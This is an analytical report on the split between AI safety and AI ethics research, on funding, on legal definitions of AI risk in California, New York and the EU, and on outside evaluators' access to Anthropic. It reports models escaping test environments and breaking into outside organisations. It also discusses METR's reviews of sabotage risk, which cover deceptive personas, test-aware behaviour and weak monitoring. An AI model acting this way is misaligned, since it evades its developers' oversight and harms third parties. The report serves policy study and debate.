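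They counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety overtook ethics in the last year. The two fields also relied on different evidence:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| use data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
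| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro were most interested in race. They argue that AI safety treats the well-being of some people as the well-being of all humanity, and they expected to find racial harm classed as bias rather than danger. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

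But Silva and Oduro's coding rules classed research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. This rule naturally puts most research on race under ethics. Silva and Oduro call that finding "partly true by construction" and do not rest their argument on it. They chose the narrow definition because it matches the one in most frontier developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must act on a danger.

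As a check, they offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. The first, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the rule had already removed many of the papers most likely to do so. The other two are better. The second is where papers appeared, which no coding rule decided. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. The third is the vocabulary each abstract used for the racial harm, which the classifying model coded separately from the paper's field. It found safety terms in only three of the 254.

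The figures for harm to people have a similar weakness, because the instructions did not count catastrophic risk on its own as a harm to people or social groups. A paper about stopping an engineered pandemic that might kill millions could therefore be recorded as mentioning no such harm. The 11 per cent shows only that safety papers rarely mention the kinds of harm ethics researchers study.

Silva and Oduro were also surprised to find only 28 papers in total on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, which one would expect a field devoted to catastrophe to study. However, they excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

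The size of the safety field depends heavily on how it is defined. Roytburg and Miller's study of 6,442 papers used a broader definition, which included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro compared labels for the papers that appeared in both studies. They agreed with 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 per cent of the safety labels, and classified most of the safety papers they disagreed on as reliability or general machine learning.

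Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same field, and that 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. Despite this separation, many active researchers do not fit neatly into one field, since 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers in the collection had used keywords from both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked how researchers respond to the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They sorted the papers into four groups:

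- **disengagement**, where a paper neither discusses the other field's positions nor combines the two fields' concerns (95.4 per cent)
- **compartmentalised coexistence**, where it includes concerns from both but does not examine the tensions between them (72 papers)
- **critical bridging**, where it takes up those tensions and looks for shared problems (59 papers)
- **radical confrontation**, where it attacks the other field's assumptions or priorities (32 papers).

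Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, although such papers were rare in both fields.

The figure of 95.4 per cent sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusing from having no reason to engage. A paper on noisy sensor data, for example, doesn't need to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The scoring was also somewhat subjective. When they checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

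Their list of shared problems is more useful. Both fields study how to learn human values, how to explain a model's outputs and whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, though often for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant appeal, while a safety researcher looks inside the model for signs of deception.

Researchers also disagree about methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most of them valued research with human participants, but technical researchers valued it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Many of the researchers said they lacked the time, money or access to participants that such research needs. If a field mostly accepts automated scores as evidence, its members will tend to study the harms that such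 scores can measure, regardless of how the field officially defines risk.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is an influential stereotype. In it, ethics researchers worry about present injustice and think AI is overhyped, while safety researchers worry about extinction and look for technical solutions. But people combine these views in many ways. For example, someone can expect very capable AI soon and worry mainly about the power it gives to companies. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because "near-term" harms such as discrimination will be with us for a long time and "long-term" ones may arrive within a decade.

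Bristow and colleagues do find real differences, chiefly over how likely people are to lose control of autonomous systems. Disagreements about urgency and money often follow from that one. People also differ in their values, with some wanting to protect the greatest number, including future generations, and others putting the worst off first.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the view that concerns about AI do not divide neatly between the safety and ethics camps. Its 272 experts each chose, from 24 types of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 27 per cent chose them. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities followed with 22 to 24 per cent each.

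Present harms may also contribute to catastrophe, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For instance, a recommendation system that spreads false rumours could make it harder for a government to contain a pandemic. Researchers who study such a system could reasonably call their work either safety or ethics.

The argument between the camps also leaves out people in the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the talk of existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms describes their situation well. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were already doing damage before large language models, and predicts that similar disruption will have much more serious consequences there. Combining the concerns of American safety and ethics researchers would not necessarily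 cover such cases.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics of the 2023 letters often said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that this claim depends on several steps. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry about extinction rather than resulted from it. Even if the talk did cause the hype, people would not necessarily have cared less about discrimination.

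Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items on existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely throughout.

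The results were less uniform than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking these experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines is quite different from years of lobbying, and a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a topic even if its members worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the better conclusion that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators'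 attention.

Silva and Oduro's counts, which provide some evidence about institutions, show that ethics research did not shrink, at least in print. It nearly quadrupled in volume and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers, while safety research grew much faster. But its share fell at the mainstream conferences, to 4.2 per cent in 2025, and nobody knows how much it would have grown without the boom in safety. Some ethics funders also kept giving. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google.

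This evidence gives little support to the claim that concern about catastrophe reduces the public's concern about present harms. The claim remains plausible but largely untested for ministries, companies and foundations.

### Who pays for the research

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, committed $500 million over five years to a joint programme called Humanity AI, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. These areas are close to the concerns of AI ethics, though much of the money may go to advocacy or the arts rather than research.

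Safety research has a different set of donors, many of them focused on global catastrophes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks them, though its figures are often best guesses and may count some money twice. Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 total, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give away $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, allocated about $29 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Several of these donors may support the same research group. FAR.AI's backers include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

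Humanity AI's promise comes to $100 million a year, which a few safety donors can match. But these totals are a poor way to compare the fields, because both include spending on things other than research, and neither includes what AI companies spend on their own safety and ethics teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding may be a primary cause of hostility between the fields, but that they did not study it. Kasirzadeh's work was supported by a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and she is also affiliated with Google DeepMind. These ties show how hard it is to study this subject independently of its funders, though they are not evidence of bias.

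Funders have a subtler power than the asbestos companies that owned the Saranac results. A foundation usually lets researchers publish, but it influences which questions they ask. A researcher who works on explaining models' decisions can propose to help rejected loan applicants or to detect deceptive AI, and will probably choose whichever goal a funder has advertised. Over time, these choices affect which papers are written, and so what later surveys of the literature find.

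Some foundations support both kinds of work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also given $450,000 in two grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. The foundation's record of the grants, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance".

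## How governments name AI risk in laws and institutes

A government can fine a company that ignores a legal definition of AI risk, while nobody has to follow a research field's definition. The legal definition determines which harms the company must look for, which office it must report them to, and which harms it need not report.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, puts duties on companies that train "frontier models", meaning very large general-purpose models. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of over $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident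 in which the model does one of the following:

- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or does something equally unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

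The definition leaves out information that people could already find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model and killed thousands would not count.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, only if the theft causes death or injury, so a developer whose model was stolen by a foreign government might not have to report it under this heading.

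While the bill was before the legislature, its threshold fell from more than 100 victims to more than 50, according to two analyses for the California State Assembly. Only the later version would have covered a disaster with 80 victims.

New York's legislature started with a different term, "critical harm". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that the original bill aimed to prevent such harm, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's provisions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported a complaint that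 the bill was rewritten at the behest of wealthy developers, but also that legislators had strengthened the governor's proposal before she signed.

The definition in the final amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost word for word California's, with the same exclusions and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The reporting rules differ. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from January 2027 developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither state chose a civil rights agency to receive these reports. Sharing a definition saves companies from assessing the same model twice, but New York has also copied California's omissions.

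### Two European terms

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a much wider idea of harm. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, does not restrict the kind of harm. The Act then regulates two categories separately.

"Systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft in 2021 had no such category, and legislators added it after ChatGPT appeared. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

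"High-risk" applies to systems with particular uses. The Act has no general formula for it. Apart from AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, a system is high-risk if its use appears in a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

A listed system can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Article 6 as quoted in Data Protection Report (2026). To qualify, it must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the provider may make this judgement about its own product.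 The provider cannot keep a system out of the category simply by telling customers to have a person involved.

### One harm under four definitions

Suppose a company builds a hiring program on a frontier model, and employers in California, New York and Europe use it to rank a million applicants. The program ranks women below equally qualified men, so 50,000 women miss out on jobs.

| Legal term | Does it cover the hiring program? | Responsible body |
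|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" (California) | No | Office of Emergency Services |
| "Catastrophic risk" (New York) | No | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| "High-risk" (EU) | Yes, with duties from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| "Systemic risk" (EU) | Arguably | The Commission's AI Office |

The American laws would not count the program's bias as a catastrophic risk, however large the loss, because the program has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed anything like the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. If each woman lost $30,000 in pay, the total would be $1.5 billion. A court might not treat lost pay as damage to property, but the laws would exclude the bias even if it did.

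Defenders of these laws can reply that discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on issues such as bias and discrimination, which makes the RAISE Act the exception. It is reasonable for separate statutes to cover separate risks, but SB 53 makes large developers look for catastrophic risks before anyone is harmed, while a woman who wants to use discrimination law generally has to suspect first that a program ranked her unfairly.

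In Europe, the program is clearly on the list of high-risk systems. European Commission guidance gives the example of a recruitment agency whose tool searches job boards and draws up a shortlist, and concludes that none of the exceptions apply. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as a death. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, which include this program, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

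Systemic risk is harder to judge. Unequal treatment of a million people affects fundamental rights on a large scale. But much simpler programs also discriminate, so the developer could argue that the harm isn't specific to the model's advanced capabilities, and that the company selling the hiring tool should be responsible for it.

### The politics of the high-risk list

Scholars mainly criticize the high-risk category for presenting a political choice as the result of risk assessment. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to 1990s Britain, where policy makers wanted to relieve industry of rules they considered excessive. Regulators who use this approach must first decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Fry argues that these decisions tend to reproduce prevailing views about whose interests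 matter, and that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm.

In Fry's example of European meat inspection, inspectors can test a carcass for salmonella, and the result helps them judge the danger to whoever eats it. No comparable test shows how much a hiring program endangers equality. Annex III lists eight areas but gives no rule for deriving them. The Commission may add a use within those areas if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed, but the Act contains no method for comparing, say, a risk to an asylum seeker with a risk to a student sitting an exam. The Commission, Parliament and national governments negotiated over the list and added the exceptions in the process.

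In older regulation, scientists were supposed to estimate a risk before politicians decided whether to accept it. Sociologists such as Brian Wynne have pointed out that this separation was a convention. In AI laws, the two steps can hardly be separated, because the things at risk are themselves political values.

This criticism seems right, but it doesn't show that the list is bad. A parliament is better placed than a committee of engineers to decide that hiring matters. The difficulty comes later, when standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights write the technical requirements, and providers judge whether their own products qualify for an exception. Those judgements are just as political, but far fewer people will notice them. The postponement was also political, since hiring programs did not become safer in July 2026.

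### How discrimination left the systemic list

The definition of systemic risk is too general for a company to test against, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, that December, no longer listed automated AI research separately. The final Code still includes it, but as a possible source of systemic risk, as Matteo Pistillo of the evaluation company Apollo Research explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). This makes sense, because AI that speeds up AI research does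 no harm by itself but could lead to systems that people cannot control.

The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies would only have to consider. The best argument for the move was that, under the Act's wording, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that discrimination is not. Critics of a long list, especially in industry, made this argument.

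Civil society groups objected strongly. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that month, complaining that the draft did not protect people's right to reliable information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office argued that the drafters had made protecting fundamental rights optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, told the Commission that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters.

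The final Code of July 2025 kept the short list but partly addressed the critics' objections. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission named the same four again as enforcement began. Signatories must also follow a wider process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The developer of the model behind the hiring program would have to consider discrimination, but could conclude that it was not a systemic risk.

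The argument from the Act's wording is weaker than it appears. People manipulated one another and broke into computers long before advanced models existed, yet both risks stayed on the list. A better version is that greater capability makes a model more dangerous as a hacker or manipulator but does not obviously make it more biased. That is plausible for a single decision but less convincing for a million of them, because employers are more likely to hand over their hiring to a model that seems very capable.

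### From safety to security

Britain made a similar change a few weeks before the third draft. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned to evaluate biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

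Kyle's reasons were that the public needed protection from people who would use AI against them, and that protecting them would help the economy benefit from the technology. He also said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that he was deeply concerned to see bias explicitly cut from the government institute's scope.

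Both men were partly right. Bias had never been the institute's main work, and ministers can reasonably reserve a small group of specialists for problems that need secret intelligence or expertise in weapons. But they could have done so without announcing that bias was out of scope, and Britain has no equally well-funded institute that tests AI models for discrimination. The institute continued to study loss of control, one of the safety researchers' more speculative worries, so the harms excluded under "security" were mostly those that concern ethics researchers.

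In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and asked them instead to work on reducing "ideological bias".

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and would examine "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would look for hidden flaws in rival countries' AI systems and oppose what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

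The case for the new remit is that a government laboratory should spend its time on hazards it can measure. But the word "demonstrable" in the remit sets a standard of proof. In June 2025, few people could have demonstrated that an AI model might escape its developer's control and attack a stranger, though a year later OpenAI and Anthropic both had examples.

### A new word for the same thing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in "What's In A Name?". An agency would use the new term for a hiring program that the statutes still call "artificial intelligence".

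The order changes nobody's duties, but it may cause some confusion. Safety researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. If officials use the word for a spam filter, anyone who wants a rule for the hypothetical system will need another name for it.

### Does the law cover an escape during a test?

The biggest current dispute over the scope of the EU AI Act is about where a risk arises rather than what type of harm it involves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

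The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The text of Article 2, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, does not extend the exemption to testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. The attack on Hugging Face took place in the real world, but it may not meet this definition, because the companies meant their tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation, and attacking Hugging Face was not the intended purpose of OpenAI's models.

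There is a serious case for applying the exemption. The Act mainly regulates products, and according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its rules should not apply to product-oriented research before release. Developers need to find out whether a model can break into networks before customers use it, and they might test less thoroughly if every such test triggered the full set of duties. The exemption does not make the hacking lawful, because research must still comply with other EU law.

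Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. One argument lawyers can use to avoid that result is that a company puts a system into service when its own staff use it for their work. Pistillo finds this plausible unless the sole purpose is scientific research, though the relevant definition refers to own use "in the Union", and much of this work happens in America. Under another recital, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties.

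The strongest argument is that, as Pistillo notes, providers of covered models must assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, including its development before release. On this reading, the Commission can ask whether a company properly assessed the risk of an escape while developing a model it later sold, without having to treat the escape as a product launch. But a company could still claim the exemption for a model it never sold, which might be its most dangerous one.

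The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption covered such escapes.

California's law has the opposite gap. It expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But if an escaped model injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception would have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show that the catastrophic risk was materially greater.

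The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

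Citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

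## Who may see and judge the evidence on AI systems

Beck asked who has the right to demand what information, and from whom. For most of the evidence about frontier models, the developer decides what to show and who sees it. The European Commission could send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because a law entitles it to answers, but most other outsiders have no such right.

### From the model to the public report

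A frontier developer holds its models, including versions it never releases, and records of the training data, the computing power used and the behaviour of earlier snapshots. It also holds transcripts, which record step by step what a model did during tests or use, and logs of anything that went wrong. Its staff select from this material, run further tests and write a risk report on the company's models. The company then removes what it considers sensitive, publishes the rest and chooses which outsiders may read the full version.

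Anthropic made many choices about its *Risk Report* (2026) before the public could read it. The report, issued in August, concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and another that it calls only "Model 2". Readers who know a model only by that name can't test it themselves.

A developer may not know everything in its own records. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

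No outsider could have demanded the January transcript, because nobody knew that it mattered. Staff found it when sharing records with an outsider made them collect files that their own search had skipped. A right to information is therefore more useful if it covers whole classes of records, not just documents that somebody can already name.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's case on misalignment

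METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment three times. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The worry is that it could, for example, tamper with safety research or with the training of its successors, and so make a catastrophe more likely.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. It also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions behind the argument. It then followed up on topics such as a "deceptive AI persona" in early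 snapshots and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but Anthropic invited it to comment publicly on the cuts to the risk report. METR found the cuts small and accepted the company's two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. Only two of the cuts affected METR's own assessment, and readers have to rely on METR's account of both. They concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it.

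METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it out where the report's evaluations would reveal it. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The exchange also improved Anthropic's report. A draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

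In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted copy and other material. It reviewed two versions of the report, and recommends reading the version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that covers the earlier one, because that was the case Anthropic first presented. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected that there was more. It would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

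That last reason now looks weaker, because an early version of the same model was involved in the January break-in, which Anthropic did not identify until August. METR's statement was still accurate, since the break-in happened during a test and not in public use, but a clean record is reassuring only if someone has checked it for incidents.

The third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. METR had less material this time. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

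The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

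The August report also includes a review by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase for this review. So one of the models under assessment had access to more of the company's records than the outside reviewers did.

METR agreed with Anthropic all three times, but its reasons changed. In 2025, METR thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. A year later, its confidence came mostly from what the models could not yet do, and that reason will weaken as they improve. Readers who saw only the verdicts would have missed this change, so METR's freedom to publish its reasons matters at least as much as its freedom to disagree.

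Anthropic could have blocked the harshest of the three reviews but let it through, which counts in its favour. Even so, a company's veto makes any collection of published reviews hard to interpret, because the public cannot know how many the company has blocked.

### The new terms of access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

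*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic gave up its veto over what its independent evaluators publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's escaped models attacked in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

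A study that METR published three weeks later shows what deep access can yield and how much of it a company may still hold back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at the company. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. METR's staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

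METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The evidence that METR could publish supports a weaker conclusion. Its main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'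 models, as explanations for the gap. A sceptic with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that development had sped up much.

METR had seen better evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

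In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regretted the redaction of the analysis of possible bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop development from accelerating further. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report. That is a reasonable compromise for one report, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A third group of experts should therefore examine that evidence.

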